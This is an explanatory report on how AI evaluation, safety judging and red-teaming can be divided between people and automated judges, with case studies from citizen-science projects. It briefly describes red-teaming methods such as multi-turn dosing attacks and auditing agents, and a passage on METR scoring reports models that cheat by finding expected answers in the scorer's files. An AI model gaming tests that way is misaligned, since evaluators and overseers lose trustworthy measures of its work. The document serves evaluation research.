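# Dividing AI evaluation and red-teaming between people and automated systems by skill

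## The work to be divided and who can do it

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do and where it fails. Much of this work consists of reading text and making decisions, such as which category a message belongs to, whether an answer is safe, or what to type next to make the system misbehave. Language models can now do some of this work, so evaluators have to choose which parts to give to people and which to machines. Human-factors engineers call this choice function allocation, and a common starting point is still Fitts's list, a 1951 inventory of what people and machines each do better.

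### Three kinds of work

Labelling means putting a piece of data into a category. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Each health message had to go into one of twelve categories, such as symptom questions, fitness coaching or medical paperwork. A message like "my knee clicks on the stairs" would go under symptom questions.

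Judging outputs means deciding how good or how safe a system's answer is. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked physicians to mark a chatbot's answer as unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example is advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby. Nothing in the wording of such an answer looks wrong, so the reader has to know about newborns to recognize the danger.

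Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its faults. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games, then to cybersecurity and later AI. A red-teamer might ask a chatbot for a dose of a painkiller, mention three messages later that the patient weighs twelve kilos, and see whether the chatbot corrects itself. Failing to do so proves that the chatbot has a fault, but CSET stresses that passing such a test does not prove it has none. Red-teaming also involves judging, because someone must decide whether each attack worked.

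### The people and the machines

Unpaid volunteers appear in AI testing mostly in public red-teaming exercises, which bring in a wider range of testers than a company employs. Citizen-science projects have relied on volunteers for far longer. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Clickworker, and the quality of their work varies a great deal. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people and language models decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers, which raised the price from a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

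Generalist red-teamers know how to attack a chatbot but may have no training in medicine, chemistry or law. Evaluators use domain experts where a layperson could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left crowd workers out of its comparisons for this reason. Evaluations can require a lot of expert labour. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical harm, 29 board-certified physicians made 12,747 annotations, or about 440 each.

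Automated systems include classifiers, which put items into fixed categories, and automated judges, which are models, usually large language models, that score or label another model's output. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used both. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into the twelve categories, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They chose a Google model as the judge so that an OpenAI model would not score replies from OpenAI's own chatbot.

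An attack generator writes hostile prompts. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, does this by using one AI system to attack the system under test. An auditing agent runs most of a test. With Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, a researcher describes in plain language what to investigate. An auditor model then plans and holds a multi-turn conversation with the target, inventing users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. People read the transcripts that score worst. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same language model can fill any of these roles, depending on its instructions.

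### Gold labels, confidence and success rates

An evaluator needs gold labels to measure how often a judge is right. These are labels the evaluator treats as correct, usually because experts or careful raters made them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for instance, checked their classifier against 100 messages that one of them had labelled by hand without seeing the classifier's choices, which matched the hand labels on 82% of the messages.

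Gold labels contain human error too. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, only one physician rated the answers to each question, so the study could not measure how often a second physician would have disagreed. The right label can also depend on how much the rater knows. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their automated judge a profile of the user based on earlier conversations, it changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had rated low-risk, even though the answers were the same.

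Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer being right. A model can state this probability, or evaluators can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, sampled a fact-checking model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid samples that agreed with the most common verdict.

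Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated judge gives 200 verdicts at 80% confidence, about 160 are right. A well-calibrated judge can still be useless. Suppose 8% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and a judge calls every answer safe with 92% confidence. The judge is perfectly calibrated because it is right 92% of the time, but it never finds a dangerous answer. A judge's confidence helps an evaluator decide which answers need a second look only if it is also lower on the answers the judge gets wrong.

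The attack success rate is the usual main result in red-teaming, and people use the name for two quantities. One is the share of attempts that succeed. The other is the share of goals, or test scenarios, in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester tries to get dangerous dosing advice about 50 drugs, with ten attempts per drug, and 25 of the 500 attempts work, the rate per attempt is 5%. If those 25 successes fall on 20 different drugs, the rate per goal is 40%.

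The gap widens with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that set the best of 392 responses per prompt under one attack method against a single response under its rival.

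Errors by whoever scores the attacks distort the rate further. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it takes for successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

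### Four ways to share 1,000 answers

Suppose a company wants to check 1,000 chatbot answers for dangerous medical advice. In tests of models from late 2024, Draelos and colleagues found between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models may differ, and the figure depends heavily on the standard used. The automated judge in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study rated roughly one in five real health conversations high-risk, on a scale where "somewhat unsafe" was enough. For this example, assume that 80 of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, and that an automated judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

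Under replacement, the judge reads all 1,000 answers and people read none. It flags 64 dangerous answers and 46 safe ones, so the company reports a rate of 11% when the true rate is 8%, and 16 dangerous answers go undetected. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a similar arrangement. Their judge scored 15,555 health conversations for safety, and one author then read 100 conversations per country and could name a concrete fault in all 128 that the judge had flagged. This is decent evidence that the flags were correct, though a reader who knows a conversation was flagged is inclined to find a fault. They acknowledge that the check gives no information about what the judge missed. In the company's case, the same check would cover the 110 flagged answers but not the 16 dangerous ones the judge missed.

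Division by task type assigns jobs to people and machines by a rule fixed in advance. Physicians might judge every answer about medicines or symptoms while an automated judge takes the rest, or an attack generator might write all the questions while physicians do all the judging. Such rules are easy to explain and staff, but they depend on knowing beforehand where the risks are. A company that sorted by topic would probably have left fitness conversations to the automated judge, since they were among the safest in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data when the judge was given each reply in isolation. When the judge was also given the user's medical conditions, the high-risk share of those conversations rose by 26 to 30 percentage points.

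With routing, the company decides separately for each answer. This is also called deferral or, in the paper by Jain and colleagues, hybridization. The judge rates all 1,000 answers and attaches a confidence to each verdict. The company accepts the verdicts with confidence above some threshold and sends the other answers, say 150, to physicians, whatever their topic. Of the 16 dangerous answers that the judge would have passed, physicians now see those with low-confidence verdicts, but those rated safe with high confidence still go through.

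With assistance, a person and a machine work on the same answer. A physician reads all 1,000 answers, and for each one the software looks up the dosing guideline or points to a doubtful sentence before the physician decides. This doesn't reduce the number of answers the physician has to read, but it may make each verdict faster or better. The known danger is over-reliance, which means following the machine's advice when it is wrong and the physician's own judgement would have been right.

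People easily confuse these arrangements because "human in the loop" can describe several of them. In this example, the physicians read 150 answers under routing and 1,000 under assistance, so the costs are very different. Evidence for one arrangement also does not carry over to another. A judge that matches human raters on average may be a candidate for replacing them, but that result does not show whether the raters would do better or worse if they saw the judge's verdict. A team can also combine arrangements, for instance by routing the uncertain answers to physicians who work with an assistant.

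Any mixed arrangement is meant to achieve complementarity, which means that people and machines together do better than either does alone. If the judge alone is right on 90% of answers and physicians alone on 93%, a combination that is right on 95% shows complementarity. A combination that is right on 92% improves on the judge but is less accurate than the physicians alone, though the company might still choose it because it costs less.

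### Why the division matters now

AI systems produce far more output than people can read. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to the OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* cites an OpenAI report that puts the volume at billions of messages a week. People in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples. At the faster pace, checking one billion messages would take 250,000 people a 40-hour week, and medical answers take longer to check than pronouns.

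A random sample is enough to estimate how often a common failure occurs. If 8% of answers are dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will usually estimate that rate to within two percentage points. But the same sample will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers, which would occur about 10,000 times in a billion answers. Red-teaming has a similar problem because there are so many things to try. Anthropic's pilot of Petri ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models, producing 1,554 multi-turn conversations, and Anthropic still considered 111 scenarios too few to explore many edge cases.

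Automated judges have outperformed typical crowd raters on some tasks. The fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues agreed with the gold labels on 87.7% of sentences, against 75.1% for the average crowd rater and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge built on GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases, scoring both against an expert auditor's labels. The judge did better on almost every metric and worked about 15 times faster. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less.

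However, a typical crowd rater is a modest standard for comparison. Jain and colleagues recruited people for general competence, without testing whether they could check facts, and compared them with a model trained to do so. Such results do not show that an automated judge can replace a physician in assessing medical safety. Draelos and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated quality metrics correlated poorly with medical experts' views of safety, although those metrics may be weaker than a current language model.

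Of the 23 red-teaming resources CSET surveyed, 18 could run tests directly on a target system. More than half of those 18 came with an AI scorer, but CSET's researcher found no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the scores were. None of the 18 had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, so for now a team that wants people to score its attacks will generally have to build that infrastructure itself. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, convened a workshop on the tension between testing at scale and keeping human expertise central.

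## What makes a task suit a person or a machine

All four arrangements in the previous section need a reason for giving one job to a person and another to a machine. Research on how to divide work between people and machines began with air-traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised a US government board on research for a future control system. They asked "What should men do and what should machines do?" and answered partly with a list of eleven abilities.

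### Fitts's list

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
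| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, Fitts's list is a lookup table. An engineer breaks a system into functions, works out which ability each function needs, and automates those whose ability is listed under machines. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a wider programme behind it, in which Fitts hoped to use training, better design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

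Several entries on the human side are out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, that is, draw general conclusions from particular examples, but machine learning now does this. Machines can also handle some judgement and improvisation. The fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues gave more accurate verdicts than crowd raters, and Anthropic's Petri invents users and tools in the middle of a test. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do.

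De Winter and Dodou (2014) still defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains how people have divided work, and they argue that it does well on the usual tests of a theory, such as plausibility, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Its central claim is that people automate a function only once a machine performs it better. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and run the controls, while people diagnose problems and plan. De Winter and Dodou are less impressed by the more detailed models that other researchers have proposed. One of these estimated a driver's mental workload from age, speed and the curve of the road to time the messages the car displayed, and they doubt that such calculations hold up outside a laboratory.

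This defence doesn't help much with planning an evaluation, because de Winter and Dodou themselves say the theory explains decisions people have already made and does not guide new ones. The theory also leaves "better" vague. An automated judge may read faster than a physician but miss more of the dangerous answers, and the list gives no way to decide whether speed or accuracy matters more. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

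### Automation changes the work left over

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the question of who does what. They argue that automating one piece of work always changes how people do the rest, so they have to adapt their skills and routines. Critics of automation use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* describes a common form of this belief, in which designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. That approach assumes that designers can fully specify the automated tasks in advance.

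Automating part of an evaluation could change the work left to people, as the 1,000 medical answers from the previous section illustrate. A physician who reads all of them encounters a dangerous answer about once in every twelve or thirteen. If the automated judge reads them first and passes on only the 110 it flags, more than half of the answers she sees are dangerous (64 of 110). She may come to expect faults and start finding them in safe answers. She also stops seeing the ordinary answers that give her a sense of what an unusual one looks like. A Fitts-style comparison would use her accuracy from when she read everything, which is now a poor guide to her accuracy in the new job.

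In reply, de Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report already contained many of these worries. The report warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose manual skill, and it called for giving operators active jobs to keep them alert. It also described four possible systems, from fully automatic control to human control with better displays, so it did not treat automation as all-or-nothing. De Winter and Dodou also object that advice to make people and machines cooperate gives no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function.

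That objection is fair. A company with 1,000 answers and five physicians still has to decide who reads what, however well everyone cooperates. But it can act on Dekker and Woods's point by measuring the physicians' accuracy in the arrangement it plans to use, on the mix of answers they will see.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* that evaluations should test how well people and AI systems perform as a team, because testing machines alone pushes developers towards replacing people. Their proposal concerns the systems being tested, but an evaluator could apply it to testers too, by scoring how well a physician and an automated judge perform together.

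### Structure, skill and feedback

Later researchers looked at features of the task instead of listing abilities. *Crowd science* (Franzoni and Sauermann, 2014) studies research projects that hand work to large groups of people and sorts that work along two dimensions.

One dimension is how well a task splits into clear, independent pieces. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies by shape, and the right answer for one image does not depend on the answer for any other. In other tasks, the parts depend on one another and nobody can define them all at the start, so contributors have to take account of what others have done. Independence and clarity are separate properties, but Franzoni and Sauermann put them on one scale because they usually go together.

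The other dimension is skill. A task may need skills that most people have, specialised skills such as using a technical tool, or expert knowledge of a scientific field.

AI evaluation includes tasks with nearly every combination of structure and required expertise. Sorting health messages into twelve topics is well structured and needs mostly common skills. Deciding whether advice could harm a newborn is just as easy to split up, since each answer can be judged separately, but it needs expert knowledge. A multi-turn attack on a chatbot is poorly structured because the attacker chooses each message based on the last reply. Writing the rating instructions for a medical evaluation is poorly structured and also needs an expert.

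Franzoni and Sauermann's map is more useful for deciding how to split up work than for deciding whether a machine can do the pieces. They drew it for human crowds, although others have since extended it to software by adding machine skills such as classification and prediction. A skill that most people have may be hard for a machine, and a rare one may be easy. Most people can recognize sarcasm without training, for example. Recalling the maximum dose of a rare drug takes a person years of study, but the figure may appear many times in a language model's training data.

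Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, asked directly which tasks suit a machine. They gave eight conditions:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- Clear feedback shows whether an answer was right.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge or common sense.
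- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the machine reached its decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- The pattern that the machine has to learn does not change quickly.
- The task needs no dexterity or physical skill.

These conditions predate today's large language models, and some now matter less. An evaluator can give an automated judge written instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples, and current models handle long chains of reasoning far better than the systems of 2017 did.

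The conditions on error, feedback and stability still help distinguish evaluation tasks. Putting a message in the wrong topic category does little damage, whereas missing the advice about salty broth could lead to a death. Evaluators seldom learn what happened to the patient, so most feedback on a safety verdict comes from other raters. In red-teaming, the pattern keeps changing because developers fix the faults that testers find, and testers then have to look for new ones. By these standards, topic labelling is a much better candidate for full automation than safety judging or attacking.

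### Stated criteria and human experience

In a position paper for a 2026 workshop, Mitts instead distinguishes measurement against stated criteria from understanding grounded in human experience. Checking whether a reply gives a drug's maximum dose would be measurement, while knowing how a reply would come across to someone whose father has just died would require understanding grounded in human experience.

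This contrast supports a division of labour only if three premises hold. First, some evaluation questions must depend on what an experience is like for the person who has it. Second, people must have access to this through their own lives in a way that models do not. Third, lacking that access must make a judge's verdicts less accurate. The first premise is easy to accept. Whether models do worse on such questions is an empirical matter that one author's position paper cannot settle.

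One objection to reserving some judgements for people is that any judgement can be broken into steps a machine can do. For example, a machine could assess whether a condolence message is cold by checking whether it acknowledges the death, puts sympathy before advice, and refers to anything the bereaved person said. Human-factors researchers have argued about this for decades. De Winter and Dodou quote Fitts's 1962 view that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could presumably build a device to perform it as well or better. On that view, the lack of such a device only shows how little psychology we know.

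A defender of the contrast can answer that someone had to write those three checks, and that person knew what it is like to receive a cold message. A message can also pass all three and still be cold, in which case someone has to notice and add a fourth. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed something like this, which they called criteria drift, when people grading the outputs of language models changed their criteria as they worked.

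Criteria drift is decent evidence that people often cannot fully state their standards in advance. It is weaker evidence that people have to do the scoring, because once someone has added the fourth check, a machine can apply it to a million messages. A model trained on thousands of ratings by bereaved readers might even predict the next rating well without anyone having written down what makes a message cold. The contrast is therefore a much stronger reason for people to supply and revise the standard than for them to apply it.

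### A hard case for "well-specified"

A task with a stated goal and an automatic scorer should be easy to give to a machine. METR, which measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, relies heavily on such tasks. It summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

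A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the expected answer in the scorer's files. An evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, accept the scorer's pass as a success, or leave the attempt out. Counting it as a failure lowers the horizon and counting it as a success raises it. METR's highest figure is more than 23 times its lowest, though the exact size of that gap means little because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. The scoring rule still matters, since it can move a model from about a day and a half of skilled work to several weeks.

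How to score an attempt that passed the test only by cheating depends on what the score is for. A manager who wants finished software gains nothing from the attempt, so she would count it as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating may leave it out, since it gives little evidence either way. A security team may care most about the cheating itself.

Once somebody has chosen a rule, a machine may well be able to apply it by reading transcripts. But the automatic scorer could not choose the rule, and the choice mattered only because the model did something the designers did not want. A task is well specified only for the behaviour its designers thought of. More capable models will probably find more ways around the specification, so this sort of decision is unlikely to go away as models improve.

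### Comparative advantage

A different argument, from the economics of trade, is that people will have a role even if machines become better at every task. Two parties can still gain by dividing tasks according to what other work each would give up to do them.

Suppose that a physician and an automated system can each label messages by topic or judge answers for safety, and that their work is equally good:

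| | Messages labelled per hour | Answers judged per hour | Labels given up per answer judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The machine is faster than the physician at both labeling and judging. But in the time it takes to judge one answer, the machine could produce ten labels and the physician only two, so the physician has the comparative advantage in judging.

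Now suppose the company has one hour of machine time and needs 100 answers judged. If the machine judges them all, it uses the whole hour and labels nothing. If the physician judges 10 of the answers, the machine finishes the other 90 in 54 minutes and labels 100 messages in the remaining six. If she labels messages instead, the company gets only her 20 labels. So she is most useful as a judge, even though the machine judges ten times faster.

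All of this depends on the company having only one hour of machine time. An hour of the physician's work frees six minutes of it. If the company can buy more machine time at $2 an hour, those six minutes are worth 20 cents. At a wage of $150 an hour, she is worth hiring only if machine time costs more than $1,500 an hour. Her comparative advantage is the same at either price, so it isn't enough on its own to make her worth hiring.

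So the argument supports using people only while machine capacity is scarce. Capacity may be scarce when a developer limits access to a new model, for example, but that is a poor basis for planning. The example also assumed that the physician's verdicts are no better than the machine's, and that a verdict has no extra value when it comes from a person. When machine capacity is plentiful, people have a role only if at least one of those assumptions is false.

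### Four grounds for a human role

People may be more accurate on some items even when the machine is more accurate overall. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checking model had a confidence of 62% or less on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the model, a difference of about 30 sentences. Trained fact-checkers might have done better than these raters.

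People's advantage here holds for one model, one group of raters and one set of sentences, and the next model may remove it. It also helps only if the evaluator can tell beforehand which items people will do better on. A team that relies on this advantage has to keep testing both its people and its machines.

People are the authority on human preferences whether or not they judge more accurately than machines. If a group finds a description of itself demeaning, a different verdict from an automated judge does not show that the group is wrong, because the group's reaction is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation*, took this approach to erasure, a harm in which language leaves out or denies a group of people. They involved stakeholders in the measurement process,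 then suggested how to refine the definition of erasure to reflect the stakeholders' views.

But people can have authority over a standard without reading every output. A company could survey 500 members of an affected group, train a judge model on their answers, and use it to predict how other members would react. The model might predict these reactions better than a paid rater from outside the group, who also has no special authority over the group's preferences. The group's authority is a good reason to ask its members what should count as harm, and to ask again as their views change, but a weak reason to employ general raters to score thousands of outputs.

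People can also be useful when they make as many errors as the machine, because their errors are independent of the machine's. In the medical example, the automated judge missed 16 of the 80 dangerous answers. If physicians also missed a fifth of dangerous answers, but were no more likely to miss the ones the judge missed, they would catch about 13 of the 16, whereas a second copy of the judge might catch none.

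Real errors may overlap more than this, since models learn from human writing and could pick up human blind spots. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* also criticises the common practice of showing people the automated judge's score and asking them to correct it. People who see a score before forming their own opinion tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. For a physician to provide an independent check, she has to record her own verdict before she is told that the judge rated an answer "safe, 95%".

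The remaining consideration is trust and accountability. A hospital, a court or a regulator may want someone to answer for a verdict. A physician can defend her reasoning under questioning and, unlike a language model, can lose her licence for carelessness. More accurate models do not remove this reason for involving a person, so it may be the most durable of the four.

However, a person's signature is worth little if she had no real chance of catching the mistake. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to question how far a human in the loop can oversee AI agents. Agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues similarly urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over if it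 broke down. The foreword to their report predicts that some readers will disagree and notes that experiments could settle the matter.

Automated judging can easily leave a person responsible for verdicts they had no time to check. A physician who signs off 1,000 verdicts in a four-hour afternoon has about 14 seconds for each, and making her responsible for them mainly protects the company. If she is there to provide accountability, she needs enough time to read the answers and the power to overrule the automated judge.

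## How citizen-science projects share work between volunteers and classifiers

Citizen-science projects ask members of the public to help with research, often by sorting more images than scientists could examine. Some combined volunteers with classifiers long before language models could judge text, and measured the errors of both. Their tasks are simpler than judging medical advice, so they are a fairly favourable test of routing and complementarity.

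### Who does what

A 2022 review of 50 papers on 42 projects placed each task on Franzoni and Sauermann's scales of structure and skill, which it extended to cover machine skills. It found no ill-structured tasks. Volunteers mostly collected observations or sorted images into set categories. These tasks were well structured, needed only common skills and rarely depended on what other volunteers did. Experts made gold labels, prepared training data and checked results, which took specialist knowledge and more coordination. Machines did recognition, such as finding animals in photographs, and prediction, such as estimating where a species lives.

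The review describes what projects did, which is a weak guide to what they should do. The reviewers mostly inferred the skills from descriptions of the tasks, because papers seldom state them. They also assumed that published papers describe mostly successful projects, so divisions of labour that failed are probably missing. Their search ended in July 2020, before today's language models existed. Individual projects give stronger evidence because several counted errors.

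### Retiring easy galaxies early

Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers sort galaxies by shape, began in 2007 as the first project on Zooniverse, a platform for online citizen science. Bit by Bit's *Galaxy Zoo* reports that the volunteers' combined labels agreed strongly with those from three earlier, smaller efforts by professional astronomers. Banerji, Lahav and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, trained a neural network on some of the volunteers' labels that reproduced more than 90% of their other classifications in each of three classes.

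The second version of the project, Galaxy Zoo 2, collected a median of 44 classifications per galaxy and had no rule for stopping early when the answer was obvious. In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018), Beck, Scarlata and colleagues replayed the stored votes to see how much of this effort the project could have saved. They used only the votes on the first question, whether the galaxy is smooth and rounded with no sign of a disk, and grouped the answers as "featured" or "not featured".

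Their first change was to stop collecting votes on a galaxy once its label was clear enough. Each galaxy starts with a 50% probability of being featured, and every vote updates that probability by Bayes' theorem. When a volunteer says "featured", the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(says featured, if it is) / P(says featured, if it is not)

The two probabilities come from the volunteer's record on galaxies that professional astronomers had labelled. An average volunteer in the study recognised 63% of featured galaxies and wrongly said "featured" for 35% of the others. A "featured" vote from this volunteer multiplies the odds by 1.8, raising a 50% probability to 64%. The same vote from a volunteer who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of galaxy multiplies the odds by 9, raising a 50% probability to 90%.

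The system retires a galaxy, or stops collecting votes on it, when the probability that it is "featured" reaches 99% or falls to 0.4%. Reaching the upper limit would take "featured" votes from eight average volunteers in a row, or from three of the better ones. Galaxies that volunteers disagree on stay in the system and collect more votes.

The system retired most galaxies after 6 to 15 votes. Over 92 days of stored votes, it retired 226,124 galaxies, while the original project had finished about 48,000 by then. Its labels matched the majority of the full vote 95.7% of the time. A flat limit of ten votes per galaxy would have used about as many votes, but less than 90% of its labels would have matched.

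### Adding a classifier

Beck and colleagues then added a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It used five measurements of each galaxy, such as how concentrated and how lopsided its light is, and trained every night on the galaxies that volunteers had retired. By day 12 its accuracy had levelled off, so the system applied it to the roughly 230,000 remaining galaxies. The system accepted only labels to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 90%, which covered more than 70,000 galaxies. The rest stayed available to volunteers, or to the classifier after further training.

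| | Days | Galaxies retired | Volunteer votes | Accuracy | Purity | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original project | 430 | 285,962 | 14,144,142 | – | – | – |
| Early retirement | 92 | 226,124 | 2,298,772 | 95.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Early retirement and classifier | 32 | 210,803 | 936,887 | 93.1% | 83.2% | 94.0% |

Purity is the share of galaxies labelled "featured" that really are, and completeness is the share of featured galaxies that get the label. The classifier cut the votes by more than half and lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, but completeness also fell, with the share of featured galaxies missed rising from 1% to 6%. An astronomer looking for featured galaxies would care much more about the share missed than about overall accuracy, and so would an evaluator looking for dangerous answers.

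The classifier retired nearly half of the finished galaxies, most of them soon after the system first applied it, and then its contribution levelled off. Volunteers retired more than half of all the featured galaxies in the sample, while the classifier retired about a fifth.

All the quality figures measure agreement with the volunteers' majority vote, which was probably sometimes wrong. The classifier called 7,060 galaxies featured when most volunteers had not. Beck and colleagues inspected several hundred of these and judged most of them to be featured. Many were disks without spiral arms or strong bars, which volunteers had apparently taken for smooth galaxies. Astronomers would also have to inspect the galaxies the classifier called smooth to know whether the classifier or the volunteers were right more often. Beck and colleagues recommend that people review a portion of what the classifier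 retires.

This was a simulation on one yes-or-no question. The saving might be smaller on the project's later questions, which ask about finer details, and live volunteers might behave differently when they see only the galaxies that are left.

### Choosing images that teach the classifier

In that system, volunteers' labels trained the classifier as a by-product, whereas active learning collects labels for that purpose. The classifier scores a pool of unlabelled images, the system sends volunteers the ones whose labels should improve the classifier most, and the cycle repeats after retraining. A classifier that already handles bright spirals learns little from another one but may learn a lot from a faint galaxy whose "arms" could be noise.

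The drawback is that volunteers no longer see a representative sample. If they disagree with the classifier on 40% of the images they receive, that figure can't be used to estimate its error rate on the other images, because the system chose the volunteers' images for being difficult. A common method is to send volunteers the images on which the classifier is least certain, so an image that it labels wrongly with high confidence may never reach a person. To measure its classifier as well as train it, a project has to include some randomly chosen images among those it sends to volunteers.

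### Averaging two opinions about a supernova

In Beck and colleagues' system, either volunteers or the classifier gives a galaxy its final label. Supernova Hunters uses both on the same image. It looks for exploding stars by subtracting an old picture of a patch of sky from a new one, leaving a spot wherever something has changed. Many of these spots are artefacts of the camera or image processing. An earlier project, *Galaxy Zoo Supernovae* (2010), relied on volunteers to screen such spots. More than 2,500 of them classified nearly 14,000 candidates in about three months and correctly identified every supernova that stood out clearly from the noise.

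Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017), in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications*, used a neural network to filter candidates before volunteers saw them. The network scored each candidate from 0 to 1, and the system discarded those that scored 0.436 or less. At least seven volunteers voted "real" or "bogus" on each remaining image, and the volunteer score was the share who voted "real". Experts then checked the highest-scoring candidates and removed about 10% as false positives before reporting the rest to other astronomers.

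Volunteers and the network had different weaknesses. When nearly all volunteers voted "real", the candidate almost always was, but they also voted down many real candidates that were hard to see. The network let most real candidates through along with a lot of artefacts. Wright and colleagues simply averaged the two scores and tested the result on 10,908 candidates, using expert labels as the truth:

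| Share of artefacts accepted | Real candidates missed by volunteers | Missed by the network | Missed by the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |

If astronomers accept letting through a tenth of the artefacts, averaging the volunteer and machine scores roughly halves the number of real candidates they miss, so the two clearly complement each other. A trained rule for combining the scores did no better than the plain average. Weighting volunteers by their past accuracy did help, lowering the earlier figure of 23.8% to 20.5%.

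Averaging worked because the two scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.12 on this sample. The network often failed on bright objects because its training data contained few of them, while volunteers were best on bright objects and struggled with faint ones. But the weak correlation may come partly from the study's design, because the network had already removed the candidates it scored lowest, and people would probably have agreed with it most often on those. The same filtering makes the network look worse in the table than it was on the full stream of data.

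For one week Wright and colleagues lowered the cut-off for the network's score from 0.436 to 0.3. The extra candidates included SN 2016fev, a supernova that the network had scored at 0.39. Every volunteer who saw it voted "real", so the average of the network and volunteer scores was about 0.7. Under the normal cut-off, the system would have discarded it before any volunteer saw it. Averaging can only rescue candidates that receive both scores, so a filter placed before the volunteers limits what they can add.

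### Labelling in groups, and correcting a model's work

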